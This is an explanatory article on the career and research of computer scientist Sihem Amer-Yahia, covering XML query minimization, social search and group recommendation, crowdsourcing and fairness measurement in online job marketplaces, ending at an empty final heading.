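# Sihem Amer-Yahia: career and research from AT&amp;T Labs and Yahoo! Research to CNRS Grenoble

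## Education and XML research at AT&amp;T Labs, 1994 to 2006

Sihem Amer-Yahia is a computer scientist who works on data management. She trained in Algiers and Paris, then spent seven years at AT&T Labs in New Jersey, working mostly on how to query XML documents. She next spent five years at Yahoo! Research and two at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, studying the tags, ratings and photographs that people post online. After that she joined CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. As a research director in Grenoble (the senior rank among CNRS's permanent researchers), she studies crowdsourcing, data exploration and fairness in online job marketplaces.

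A database system is a program that stores data and answers queries. A query is a request for data in a formal language, such as a request for all books published after 1990 or every employee of one department. The query specifies what data to return, and the system chooses how to find it, including which index to read and the order of the steps. Database researchers design query languages and methods for answering queries, and much of their work consists of showing that a method that takes less computation gives the same answer as one that takes more. Much of Amer-Yahia's early work is of this kind. She published a large part of it at VLDB (Very Large Data Bases), a leading conference run by the VLDB Endowment that shares its name with a journal, and at SIGMOD, the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery's data management group.

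### Loading an object database

According to the dates on her home page, Amer-Yahia earned an engineering degree in 1994 from INI, the national computing institute in Algiers, a master's degree from Paris Dauphine in 1995 and a doctorate in 1999. She did the doctorate at Paris-Orsay and at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. Her thesis was on bulk loading, or putting a large amount of data into a database in one operation, and in particular on moving data from a relational database into an object database.

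A relational database keeps data in tables, and one row refers to another by repeating a value. For example, an employee's row contains the number 12 to show that the employee works in department 12. In an object database, the employee object points to the department object through an identifier that the system assigns when it creates the department. A program that migrates the tables therefore has to turn every such number into a pointer. The department object may be anywhere on the disk, or may not exist yet, in which case the program has to come back later and change an employee it has already written. Wiener and Naughton, in *OODB Bulk Loading Revisited* (1995), wrote that these references made naive loading algorithms "slow to the point of being unusable".

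At VLDB, Amer-Yahia, Cluet and Delobel (1998), in *Bulk-Loading Techniques for Object Databases and an Application to Relational Data*, proposed generating loading programs automatically instead of writing them by hand. They were building a tool, RelOO, that could read from any relational system with the standard ODBC interface and write to O2, an object database. The user describes the migration in a declarative language, specifying which tables become which objects and how the objects should be arranged on disk, for example in sorted order or with related objects close together. RelOO then derives a loading program and rewrites it into a faster one.

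Rewriting loading programs required some new theory. An ordinary query optimizer may replace one expression with another if both return the same answer. A loading program changes the database, so Amer-Yahia and her co-authors introduced equivalences that account for each version's effects on the stored objects. For example, one program might create all the departments and then the employees, while another creates each department together with its employees. Both can produce the same objects and pointers but may store them in a different order on disk, which matters if the user has asked for employees to be stored next to their department. The optimizer also has to allow for the division of a long load into transactions, units of work that the system either completes or undoes as a whole.

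This particular migration has dated because object databases did not displace relational ones, but the loading problem is still relevant. Amer-Yahia and Cluet (2004) treated it more generally in *A declarative approach to optimize bulk loading into databases*. Their example was the data warehouse, a database for analysis that regularly takes in large volumes of new data. Loading speed depends on the resources free at both the source and the target, and they wanted the system to adapt its plan to both. In their view, commercial loaders and earlier research had neglected the basic database principle that users should describe data logically and leave the physical steps to the system.

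### Tree patterns and how to shorten them

Amer-Yahia joined AT&T Labs after the doctorate; Amer-Yahia, in *Sihem bio*, gives her title there as Member of Technical Staff. One of her first papers from AT&T, with H. V. Jagadish, Laks Lakshmanan and Divesh Srivastava in 2000, concerned LDAP directories, in which organisations record their people and machines as a hierarchy. A hierarchy is a tree, and so is a document in XML, a text format that stores data as nested, labelled elements:

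```
<book>
  <title>Persuasion</title>
  <author>
    <lastname>Austen</lastname>
  </author>
</book>
```

Here `title` and `author` are children of `book`, while `lastname` is a child of `author` and a descendant of `book`. A tree pattern query is a small tree of labels to match inside such a document. Each edge requires either a child or a descendant at any depth, and one output node marks the part of the document to return. The system answers the query by finding every way to match the pattern to the document so that the labels agree and the required relationships hold. A pattern can contain redundant nodes because two of its nodes can match the same element.

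In XPath, the standard notation for paths through XML, the query `book[author][author/lastname]` finds books that have an author and also have an author with a last name. Its pattern has four nodes: the book, an author, another author, and a last name below that other author. Any book that satisfies the longer branch has an author, so the shorter branch is redundant. Removing it leaves `book[author/lastname]`, which has three nodes and returns the same books from any document. If the longer branch were removed instead, the query would also return books whose only author has no last name, such as a committee.

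To apply this reasoning mechanically, an algorithm looks for a way to map the pattern into itself that preserves labels and edges, keeps the output node in place, and moves some other node. In the example, the bare author moves onto the other author and everything else stays in place, which proves that the bare author is redundant. If the query returned the bare author instead of the book, that node could not move and all four nodes would be needed, because the query would then return every author of a book that has at least one author with a last name.

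The time needed to match a tree pattern depends on its size, so Amer-Yahia, Cho and colleagues looked for the smallest equivalent of any given pattern. In *Minimization of tree pattern queries* (2001), they proved that every pattern has exactly one smallest equivalent, which a system can reach by deleting redundant leaves one at a time until none remain. The journal version, *Tree pattern query minimization* (Amer-Yahia and colleagues, 2002), attributed the method's efficiency to two facts: a node cannot be redundant unless its children are, and the order of deletions does not matter. The algorithm can therefore start at the leaves and never has to reconsider a choice. An efficient method was not guaranteed to exist, because tree patterns are a special case of the conjunctive queries of relational databases, for which minimization is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as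 queries grow.

The system can remove more of a query when it has rules about the data. If every book has an author, `book[author]` can be shortened to `book`. That rule alone can't shorten `book[author/lastname]`, because an author might not have a last name. If a second rule says that every author has one, the system can reduce the query to `book[author]` and then, using the first rule, to `book`. It can then list all the books without looking inside any of them.

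To automate this, Amer-Yahia and her co-authors first add to the pattern whatever the rules guarantee. Under the rule "every book has an author", the pattern `book[author]` gains a second, artificial author. The original author can now map onto the artificial one, so the ordinary algorithm deletes it, and a last step removes the artificial node. The authors called it surprising that this simple sequence always produces the unique smallest query. It can be slow in practice, they acknowledged, because a distant part of the pattern may make a node redundant, so they added a faster procedure that passes labels up the pattern from the leaves and removes the redundancies it can detect locally. Running this procedure first leaves less work for the full algorithm. They reported that the techniques were effective in their experiments.

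The 2001 paper allowed for required children ("every book has an author"), required descendants (the same at any depth) and subtypes ("every science college is a college"). In *Efficient Algorithms for Minimizing Tree Pattern Queries* (2002), Ramanan showed that the paper's guarantee can fail when subtypes are present. The counterexample is a query for science colleges at universities that also have a college with a department with a lab. Under the rules, a science college is a college, a science department is a department, every science college has a science department, and every science department has a lab. Any science college therefore meets the extra condition by itself, and the five-node query should shrink to two nodes, a university and its science college. The 2001 procedure doesn't shrink the query because it adds the guaranteed department and the guaranteed lab separately under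 the science college, while the proof requires the lab to be inside the department.

Ramanan repaired this by adding the whole chain, and also found faster algorithms for the cases that the 2001 method handles correctly. With *n* for the number of nodes in the pattern, the running times grow as follows:

| Rules about the data | Amer-Yahia and colleagues (2001) | Ramanan (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| None | *n*⁴ | *n*² |
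| Required children and descendants | *n*⁶ | *n*² |
| The same, with subtypes | May miss the smallest query | *n*⁴ |

For a pattern of ten nodes, *n*⁶ is a million and *n*² is a hundred, though actual running times also depend on constant factors. The speed-up comes from finding all the redundant nodes in one pass instead of testing them one at a time. Ramanan kept the 2001 paper's definition of the problem and its theorem that the smallest query is unique.

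The paper's formulation of the problem has lasted better than its algorithms. In *A Survey of XML Tree Patterns* (2017), Hachicha and Darmont trace all research on the problem back to this "pioneer paper". Its method depends on a restricted query language. Once patterns may contain wildcards, which match any label, deleting redundant nodes no longer always produces the smallest pattern. In *Minimization of Tree Patterns* (2018), Czerwiński, Martens and colleagues proved that the problem is then among the hardest in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. This settled a question open since the early work.

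### From exact matches to ranked answers

When XML comes from many sources, an exact query can miss relevant answers. One publisher may put `author` directly under `book` while another wraps it in a `contributors` element, so a pattern that requires `author` to be a child of `book` misses all of the second publisher's books. In *Tree Pattern Relaxation* (2002), Amer-Yahia, Cho and Srivastava let the system loosen the pattern, for instance by accepting a descendant where the query specified a child. Unlike minimization, which leaves a query's answers unchanged, this can add answers. Each node and edge in the pattern has one weight for an exact match and another for a relaxed match. The system uses these weights to score the answers and lists the closest matches first.

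Text search systems usually ranked their results, and XML documents are full of text. Yet XQuery, the main query language for XML, could do little with that text beyond looking for a string of characters. Case, Dyck and colleagues (2011) give two examples in *XQuery and XPath Full Text 1.0*. A search of news items for the string "lease" also finds a company that "releases" a new product, and a string search for "mouse" misses "mice", which a search by linguistic stem should find. XQuery's data model did not represent words or their positions in the text, so a query could not include a condition such as "these two words within five words of each other".

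Amer-Yahia, Botev and Shanmugasundaram (2004), in *TeXQuery*, supplied the missing layer. Their extension has building blocks for phrases, distance between words, stemming, thesauri and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". The blocks are composable, so that a user can build a complicated search by nesting simple ones: a phrase close to any form of a given verb, for example. A text search can sit inside an XQuery expression and an XQuery expression inside a text search, and a further construct gives each result a score. In the syntax of the later standard, which Fischer (2011) taught in a lecture at Freiburg with a query much like this one, a ranked search of books looks as follows:

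```
for $b in /book
let score $s := $b contains text "tree" ftand "pattern"
                distance at most 5 words
order by $s descending
return $b
```

The second line scores each book by how well it satisfies the text condition, and the fourth puts the best matches first. The path `/book` could be replaced by a long structural condition of the kind tree patterns express.

The three researchers also took TeXQuery to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web and had a task force working on full-text search. All three became editors of the resulting specification. Its first public draft, *XQuery 1.0 and XPath 2.0 Full-Text* (Amer-Yahia, Botev and colleagues, 2004), came out on 9 July 2004. Amer-Yahia was listed first of eight editors, who included people from Oracle, IBM, Microsoft and the Library of Congress. At AT&T Labs she also helped test whether the language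 could work. *GalaTex* (Curtmola, Amer-Yahia and colleagues, 2005) described the first complete implementation, intended as a reference for other developers.

The standard took much longer than the research. According to W3C's *XQuery and XPath Full Text 1.0 publication history*, the consortium issued it as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 17 March 2011. Amer-Yahia's *Publications* dates the Recommendation to May 2008, but the version of 16 May 2008 was a Candidate Recommendation, a stage before final approval. Two more candidate versions and a Proposed Recommendation followed. The final Recommendation lists Amer-Yahia among ten editors and still places her at AT&T Labs, which she had left about five years earlier. W3C's *XQuery and XPath Full Text 3.0* (2014), a draft of the next version, updated the grammar to match a newer version of XQuery but made no substantive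 changes.

The editors deliberately let each implementation decide how to split text into words, and the standard only recommends that implementations disclose their rules. Two conforming systems can therefore return different books for the same query. This was probably unavoidable in a standard meant for many languages, some of which do not put spaces between words, but it makes a full-text query less portable than a tree pattern, whose answer depends only on the document.

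Amer-Yahia's last papers at AT&T Labs dealt with ranking answers efficiently. Top-k processing finds the *k* best-scoring answers without computing the score of every item, so a search that shows ten results need not fully score a million candidates. Typically the system tracks the highest score that each partly evaluated candidate could still reach, and drops the candidate once that falls below the *k*-th best score found so far. In 2005 she published such a method for XML with Amélie Marian, Nick Koudas and Srivastava, along with a study of how to combine structure and text in one score. According to the VideoLectures biography *Sihem Amer-Yahia*, she later reworked top-k algorithms at Yahoo! Research for data from the bookmarking site Delicious and the photograph site Flickr.

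## Social search and recommendation at Yahoo! Research and in Qatar, 2006 to 2012

Amer-Yahia was a Senior Research Scientist at Yahoo! Research from 2006 to 2011. Her earlier XML work ranked documents by how well they matched a query, so two people who typed the same query got the same answers. At Yahoo! she studied sites where the best answer depends on who is asking. The change shows in her list of 2007 papers, which includes one on personalizing XML search and another titled *Challenges in Searching Online Communities*.

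Yahoo! had the data for this work. Its sites served more than half a billion users a month, according to Baeza-Yates and Ramakrishnan in *Data Challenges at Yahoo!*. Delicious users chose their own tags for the web addresses they saved, and photographs on Flickr often included a time and a place. Amer-Yahia also used data from Yahoo! Personals, a dating service, according to the VideoLectures biography *Sihem Amer-Yahia*. In 2010 she, Fernando Diaz and Don Metzler published a paper on ranking in online dating.

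### Predicting bookmarks on Delicious

In 2008, Julia Stoyanovich, Amer-Yahia, Cameron Marlow and Cong Yu published an early experiment that tested how well other people's bookmarks predict a user's own. They used one month of Delicious data from 2006, covering 116,177 users, 175,691 web addresses and about 2.3 million tagging actions (Amer-Yahia and Leroy, 2017, *Introduction to the Social Web Recommendation and Mining*). They built "hotlists" of ten addresses from the first three weeks of data and tested them on the fourth. For each kind of hotlist, they reported its coverage, meaning how well it predicted a user's interests, and the share of users for whom they could build one.

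| Source of the ten addresses | Coverage | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Most tagged on the whole site | 3% | 100% |
| Most tagged under the user's favourite tag | 9% | 100% |
| Most tagged by the user's declared friends | 43% | 31% |
| Most tagged by people who share over 30% of the user's addresses | 61% | 1.2% |

Part of this improvement may come from the users rather than the method, since people who share many bookmarks with others may be easier to predict. Another comparison avoids that problem by using the same users for both methods. The researchers looked for agreement within a single tag, because a person may agree with an adviser about research and with their mother about cooking. For 1,235 users with a strong interest in two tags, hotlists drawn from everyone with those interests (26,856 people on average) had 17% coverage, while hotlists drawn from the people who had also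 saved the same pages under those tags (227 on average) had 82% coverage.

### Network-aware search

If a small circle of people predicts a user's interests this well, a search engine should rank pages by what that circle thinks of them. *Efficient Network-Aware Search in Collaborative Tagging Sites* (Amer Yahia, Benedikt and colleagues, 2008) presents a fast way to do this. Each user has a network, such as declared friends or people who tag the same pages. When the user searches for "music", a page gets one point for every member of the network who gave it that tag. If the query has several tags, the system adds up the points. Because users have different networks, the same page can score 40 for one user and zero for another.

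Search engines normally keep a list of pages for each word, sorted by score, and read only the top of the list. In network-aware search, scores differ from user to user, so the direct approach is to keep a separate list for each tag and user pair. The researchers calculated that with this approach a site with 100,000 users and a million items would need an index of about a terabyte, and they thought real sites might need much more.

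They proposed keeping one list per tag and storing with each page the highest score it has for any user. Suppose the list for "music" starts with page P, whose highest score is 30, followed by Q with 12 and R with 5, and that Ana wants the single best page. The system reads P and finds that only 2 of its taggers belong to Ana's network. Q could still score as much as 12, so the system reads Q and finds that it scores 9. Neither R nor any page below it can score more than 5 for anyone, so the system stops and returns Q. The answer is always correct, but finding it can take a long time. If Q had scored only 1 for Ana, the system would have kept reading until the stored scores fell to 2.

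The experiments used the Delicious data described above, from which the researchers had removed rarely used tags and pages. An index with separate lists for each user had 62,973,876 entries, about 850 times as many as the shared index, which had 74,181. The shared index slowed searches mainly for users whose networks had tagged little. For the query "software programming", the system made an average of 18,036 reads from the shared lists for these users, compared with 61 from lists of their own. Pages score low for such users, so the system has to read far down a list whose order reflects other people's networks.

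A compromise is to cluster users whose networks overlap. The system keeps one list per tag and cluster, and stores each page's highest score within the cluster, which is usually closer to any one member's score. Finding the best clusters is NP-hard even with only two, so the researchers used standard graph-clustering software. With 200 clusters, the index had 3.0 or 4.4 million entries, depending on the clustering method. Compared with the single shared list, the larger version reduced accesses by an average of 67% for users with the most active networks and 84% for those with the least active. For "software programming", users with the least active networks still needed about 28 times as many reads as they would have with their own lists.

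The researchers also tried clustering the taggers instead of the people searching. This index stayed small, with fewer than 181,000 entries even for 500 clusters, because it rarely repeats a page. However, a search has to read a list for every cluster that contains members of the user's network. For the 46% to 68% of users whose networks fell into at most three clusters per tag, accesses dropped by 94 to 97%. The method can be much worse for other users. One user's 323 taggers were spread over 80 clusters, and the search needed 26 times as many accesses as with the plain shared list. A site can identify such users in advance and give them a different index.

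All six test queries combined four popular tags from the same area (software, programming, tutorial and reference), so the results may not hold for rarer subjects. The scoring rule is also crude, because a close friend's tag counts as much as a distant acquaintance's. A later paper, *Network-aware Search in Social Tagging Applications*, uses social links to determine how much each person's tags count. It criticises earlier solutions in general for making strong simplifying assumptions or failing to scale to even moderately large sites.

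### Recommending to a group

Most recommender systems serve one person at a time. They might predict a user's rating of an unseen film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Friends who want to watch a film together need one choice based on several sets of predictions. The system could pick the film with the highest average predicted rating, or it could use the "least misery" rule and score each film by its lowest predicted rating in the group.

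A divisive film and a safer one can have the same average rating and the same lowest rating. In an example from Amer-Yahia and Leroy's slides, three friends would rate *The Godfather* 5, 1 and 1, and *Roman Holiday* 3, 3 and 1. Both measures are the same for the two films, although the friends disagree much more about *The Godfather*. In *Group Recommendation* (2009), Amer-Yahia, Basu Roy and colleagues therefore combined a group's rating of an item with a measure of how much its members disagree. The group's rating can be the average or the lowest of the members' ratings, and the disagreement can be the variance or the average difference between pairs of members.

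Take two items on a 5-point scale, with the average rating and low disagreement weighted equally:

| Item | Predicted ratings | Average rating | Average pairwise disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 0.6 |
| B | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

For item A, the differences between pairs of ratings are 0, 4 and 4, which average 2.67. Dividing the average rating and the average difference by 5 gives a rating of 0.73 and a disagreement of 0.53. The score is the average of 0.73 and 1 − 0.53, or 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.8 for item B, so the group gets B.

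With equal weights, an item that all three people would rate 1 scores 0.6 because they agree perfectly. That is the same score as item A, which two of them would love. A practical system would have to give less weight to disagreement or exclude items with low ratings.

Disagreement also makes the best items harder to find efficiently. Top-k methods can stop early only if a higher rating never lowers an item's score, but here it can. If one person's rating of item B rises from 4 to 5, the item's score falls from 0.80 to 0.77. In *Space Efficiency in Group Recommendation*, Basu Roy, Amer-Yahia and colleagues (2010) describe algorithms that keep lists of disagreements between pairs of users alongside the lists of predicted ratings. Less disagreement always raises an item's score, so the system can read both kinds of list from the best end and stop early again. The disagreement lists take up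 a lot of space, since 100,000 users form about five billion pairs. The journal paper adds two ways to save space by using behaviour that users share.

### Varied recommendations and travel itineraries

Accurate recommendations can still be repetitive. Someone who saves three Python tutorials may get ten more. Yu, Lakshmanan and Amer-Yahia, in *It Takes Variety to Make a World* (2009), called this over-specialization. The usual remedy is to group items by an attribute, such as a film's genre, and recommend only a few from each group, but web addresses on Delicious had no such attributes.

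In *Recommendation Diversification Using Explanations* (2009), the same three researchers showed how to diversify recommendations by comparing the reasons for each one, without using the content of the recommended pages. If the system recommends a page because the user saved certain other pages, those saved pages are its explanation. Two recommendations with the same explanation count as similar, and two whose explanations have nothing in common count as different. Because the system doesn't look at content, it may treat two nearly identical pages as a varied choice if it found them through different saved pages.

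In the Flickr project, De Choudhury, Feldman and colleagues built a system that planned a day's sightseeing from other tourists' photographs (*Automatic Construction of Travel Itineraries using Social Breadcrumbs*, 2010). A tourist who photographs the Louvre at 10:00 and again at 12:00, and then the Eiffel Tower at 13:00, has spent at least two hours at the Louvre and at most one hour travelling. The system discarded people whose photographs of a city spanned more than 21 days, since they probably lived there. From the remaining photographs it estimated typical visit and travel times. It valued each sight by its number of visitors multiplied by the length of a visit, and looked for the most valuable route that fitted into the time available. This problem is also NP-hard, so the system used an approximate method.

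The team compared its twelve-hour itineraries for Barcelona, London, New York, Paris and San Francisco with the routes of commercial bus tours. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged them after showing that they could recognise three lesser-known sights in the city. Of these workers, 66% found the generated itinerary more useful than the bus tour, and 14% found it less useful. They judged the plans on a screen, without having followed them in the city. The bus companies did not publish visit times, so the team filled these in from its own data, and the test mainly compared routes.

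### News analysis at QCRI

Amer-Yahia moved to the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha in May 2011, according to her VideoLectures biography. As a Principal Research Scientist there, she led research in social computing, the study and use of data that people leave online. Much of the data now came from readers of the news.

Amer-Yahia, Anjum and colleagues (2012) presented *MAQSA*, a system they built with researchers from MIT and the Al Jazeera network. News sites already counted tweets and Facebook likes for each article. MAQSA gathered all the articles on a topic, such as Libya or the Arab Spring, and summarised how readers responded. An editor could see a timeline of comments and click on a date to find that day's most discussed articles and related tweets. Maps showed where the commenters were and which words they used most. Al Jazeera English supplied the comments and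 the commenters' IP addresses.

MAQSA also mapped whether comments were positive or negative, using dictionaries that label words as one or the other. The researchers knew this was unreliable across subjects, since "power", for example, is more often positive in sport than in politics. They were developing a way to learn the vocabulary of each topic, and planned user studies to choose among three methods of identifying topics. The paper describes a demonstration and gives no accuracy figures, so an editor would have had little basis for trusting the sentiment maps. The blog iRevolutions reported that QCRI had since added features for Al Jazeera to try on its site, but that these had not yet launched.

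Readers' comments also proved useful for recommending articles. News sites usually recommend whatever is popular or recent. In *Real-Time Recommendation of Diverse Related Articles*, Abbar, Amer-Yahia and colleagues (2013) looked for articles that were similar to the one being read but different from one another. They measured difference by the sentiment of the comments and the entities mentioned in them, such as people and places. Two articles about the same battle could count as different if one had drawn angry comments about oil and the other approving comments about NATO. As in the earlier idea of comparing explanations, the variety comes from what people did with an item rather than from a label on it. In a user study with opinion articles from Al Jazeera and Reuters, they compared this approach with diversity based on content and found support for using entities and sentiment. Performance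 tests showed that the method was fast enough to run while someone was reading.

### The move to CNRS

By the time that paper appeared, Amer-Yahia was at CNRS in Grenoble, but sources differ on when she left Qatar. Amer-Yahia and Leroy's slides list her as a CNRS research director of the first class (DR1) at the Laboratoire d'Informatique de Grenoble (LIG) from December 2011. They also list her at QCRI in "2011-12", and the MAQSA paper, which she and her colleagues presented in May 2012, still gives her a QCRI address.

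Her home page, *Sihem Amer-Yahia*, lists two years at QCRI before CNRS. These cannot be two full years if she arrived in May 2011 and started at CNRS that December, but they may be the calendar years 2011 and 2012. The two starting dates are specific and do not conflict, so they are probably right. It is unclear when she stopped working for QCRI, and whether she held both posts for part of 2012 or just kept the Doha address on work she had done there.

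## Crowdsourcing, data exploration and fairness research in Grenoble

After her work on bookmarks and news comments, Amer-Yahia began studying people who find paid work through websites when she was in Grenoble. CNRS (2020) named her as leader of LIG's SLIDE team in a booklet on that year's medal winners and described her field as large-scale data management and its application to social computing. She later joined another LIG team, DAISY, where she co-supervises seven doctoral students, according to the team's *people* page. Her home page lists a term as LIG's deputy director from 2021 to 2026.

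### Assigning tasks to people

Crowdsourcing divides work into tasks that many people do through an online platform. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied the judges for Amer-Yahia's itinerary study, workers choose from a list of small tasks, such as labelling an image or transcribing a receipt. She and her co-authors studied what happens when an algorithm chooses tasks for the workers.

The simplest approach is to match skills to requirements. In *Humans in Online Job Markets*, Amer-Yahia (2020) described a version for tasks that need a team. Each task has a budget, a required level of expertise and an expected quality. Each worker has a skill level, an expected wage and a likelihood of accepting the task. The algorithm looks for the teams that will produce the best work for the money. To test it, the researchers measured workers' skills with eight multiple-choice questions per task.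 They then asked 20 workers to write reports together on five topics, including political unrest in Egypt and electric cars. Another 150 workers judged the reports for qualities such as completeness, neutrality and grammar.

Some of the reports were poor even though the teams had the right skills, because members held conflicting opinions and undid one another's edits. The researchers therefore also took into account affinity, or how well a team's members are likely to get on, and critical mass, the size beyond which extra people stop helping. Their revised method picks one large group with high affinity that meets the skill and cost requirements, then splits it into teams of workable size while keeping affinity high between the teams. In a translation task with 120 workers, grouping people by region worked better than grouping them by age or gender.

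Even a worker who suits a task may get bored and leave. With Julien Pilourdault, Senjuti Basu Roy and Dongwon Lee, Amer-Yahia tried to estimate what motivates each worker. Their model balances variety, which makes the work more interesting, against pay. Because this balance differs between workers, the system learns it over successive rounds of tasks. If someone passes over a well-paid set of near-identical images to try a different kind of task, the next round should offer more variety. The researchers compared this method with choosing tasks only for relevance to the worker or only for diversity, and recorded when people ended their sessions. Amer-Yahia reports that taking motivation into account kept workers longer. Longer sessions help the platform, but they help workers only if the pay or the experience is worth the extra time.

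She also wanted workers to gain new skills. In 2019 she, Mohammadreza Esfandiari and Basu Roy published a method for forming groups whose members can learn from one another, again taking affinity into account.

### Exploring groups of users

Amer-Yahia's work on data exploration is also about groups. A film's average rating may hide that students love it and their parents hate it, and an analyst who doesn't already suspect this has to find the groups that differ. There are usually too many to check by hand. Five attributes with four values each give 3,125 possible groups if the analyst can leave any attribute open. User group analytics is the study of how to find the interesting groups and move between them. The system shows a few groups, the analyst picks one, and the system suggests where to look next. The tools Amer-Yahia lists from this period include VEXUS (2018), for exploring groups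 of users, and COVIZ (2019), which applies the idea to groups of patients.

### Measuring unfairness in a ranking

The number of possible groups is also the main technical difficulty in her research on fairness. An online job marketplace is a website that ranks or matches workers and jobs. For example, someone who needs a cleaner can search TaskRabbit and receive a ranked list of people. A personal characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, is a protected attribute if treating people unequally based on it counts as discrimination. French criminal law lists 23 protected attributes, by Amer-Yahia's count. Group fairness requires an algorithm to treat groups defined by these attributes alike.

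Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Fairness of Ranking in Online Job Marketplaces*, looked at groups of workers defined by any combination of attributes, because checking one attribute at a time can miss a large gap. Suppose a site has equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women, and gives young men and older women a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.4. Men, women, young people and older people all average 0.6, yet half the workers score twice as high as the other half.

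Their method starts with a scoring function, which gives each worker a score between 0 and 1 based on qualifications such as a language test and an approval rate. The function doesn't use protected attributes, but its scores can still differ between groups if the qualifications do. For each group, the method counts how many people fall into each range of scores. Here are two groups with three ranges:

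| Share of the group with | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The researchers compare such distributions by Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of people moved multiplied by the distance they move. To turn A into B, 0.3 of the group must move from high to low, a distance of two ranges, so the result is 0.6 range widths. If the three ranges divide the scale from 0 to 1 equally, that is 0.2 in score. The measure reflects how far apart the scores are, so moving the same 0.3 only from high to middle would give half the distance.

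With more than two groups, the method averages the distance over all pairs and searches for the division of workers that makes this average largest. A program that tried every division was still running after two days with only six attributes, so the researchers proposed two faster methods that may miss the best answer.

The first, called "balanced", divides everyone by the attribute that gives the widest average gap. If that is gender, it then divides both men and women by the remaining attribute that widens the gap most. It stops when no further division would widen the gap. The second, "unbalanced", checks separately whether to divide each group further, so it can divide men by language while leaving women as one group.

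The researchers tested both methods on simulated workers. In one test, they wrote a deliberately unfair function that gave every man a score above 0.8 and every woman a score below 0.2. The balanced method correctly divided 7,300 workers by gender alone and found a gap of 0.80. The unbalanced method divided them into too many groups and found a gap of only 0.04, though it did better in some other runs.

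In a harder test, Elbassuoni and colleagues used data with no bias in it, assigning all the attributes and qualifications at random. Their two methods still found gaps of 0.15 to 0.26. The gaps were widest for functions that used one qualification instead of two, and the researchers concluded that using fewer qualifications makes unfairness more likely.

Small groups may be a better explanation. Even with five bands each for age and experience, the six attributes allow 1,800 groups, so most groups in a sample of 500 workers would have one member or none. The distance between two one-person groups is the difference between two people's scores. If scores are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, the range in the simulation, two people picked at random differ by 0.25 on average. For the functions with one qualification, the two methods found gaps of 0.246 to 0.257 among the 500 workers. Averaging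 two qualifications brings people's scores closer together, which would explain the narrower gaps for the other functions. A gap of 0.25 on a real site could therefore mean very little. One remedy would be to shuffle the scores among the workers, rerun the search, and see how much wider the real gap is.

Ghizzawi, Marinescu and colleagues (2019) turned the method into an interactive tool, *FaiRank*, for auditors monitoring a marketplace, employers who want to see how a change in the scoring function affects candidates, and workers comparing sites. FaiRank can also work when some attributes are anonymous, or when the user can see only the ranking and not the scores, which matters because outsiders rarely know a site's formula. Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and Ghizzawi returned to the subject in a thirty-page journal article, *Fairness of Scoring in Online Job Marketplaces*, which SLIDE's *Publication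 List* dates to December 2020.

### TaskRabbit and Google

The researchers then applied these ideas to real sites. One data set covered TaskRabbit's 20 most popular services in 45 US cities. It included 2,182 workers and 287 queries, each for one service in one city. The researchers recorded each worker's rank and used profile pictures to assign a gender and an ethnicity. They did not use badges, reviews or hourly rates.

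Amer-Yahia reports that men made up 83% of the top 50 results in 89 queries, apparently those where gender produced the widest gap. If so, the figure describes only those queries, not the whole site. Interpreting it also requires knowing the share of men among all the workers offering those services. If 80% of the people who assemble furniture in a city are men, a list that is 83% men is close to what one would expect.

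For a larger study, *Fairness in Online Jobs* (2020), Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and colleagues collected data from TaskRabbit and Google's job search. The TaskRabbit data, from June to August 2019, covered 3,311 workers in 56 cities and 5,361 combinations of job and place. The two sites need different measures because TaskRabbit ranks workers and Google ranks jobs. On Google, the researchers examined whether people from different groups see different jobs when they make the same search. One measure they used was the Jaccard index, the number of results that two lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. If two people each see ten jobs and five are the same, the lists contain 15 distinct jobs, and the index is 5/15, or one third.

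The researchers also measured unfairness for one group at a time. For a given job and city, they compared a group with every group that differed from it in just one attribute. For instance, they compared Black women with Black men, Asian women and white women. In an illustration for home cleaning in San Francisco, Amer-Yahia gives the three distances as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, which average to an unfairness value of 0.38 for Black women.

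Once each combination of group, job and place has a value, a user can ask which groups a site treats least equally, or which of several cities is fairest for women looking for event work. There can be very many combinations, so the researchers found the most and least unfair cases by adapting top-k algorithms, which Amer-Yahia had earlier used for XML documents and bookmarks.

### What causes a gap

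A wide gap between two groups does not prove that the site's algorithm is biased. One group may have more experience on average, or customers may give it better reviews for the same work. An algorithm that ranks people by reviews would reproduce the customers' prejudice without adding to it. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, suspected that this was happening at TaskRabbit. In the university's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces*, Wilson also warned that outsiders "can never say for sure how the algorithms work".

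The remedy depends on the cause. If the formula is at fault, the site can change it, but if the reviews are biased, a new formula that relies on them may have the same problem. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, tried to separate gender bias caused by the algorithm from bias caused by users or by inequality in society. They tested two LinkedIn algorithms against the principle that equally qualified candidates should have equal opportunities.

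Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and their co-authors instead define unfairness as unequal treatment of groups by the scoring function, and measure it by the difference in scores, whatever its source. Once the method has found the widest gap, they leave the response to the user or the platform. This is reasonable for a tool that helps an auditor decide where to look, but it does less to justify the word "discrimination", which Amer-Yahia uses for the same kind of measurement in her talk. She acknowledges there that explaining discrimination and repairing it are open questions.

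### Public statements

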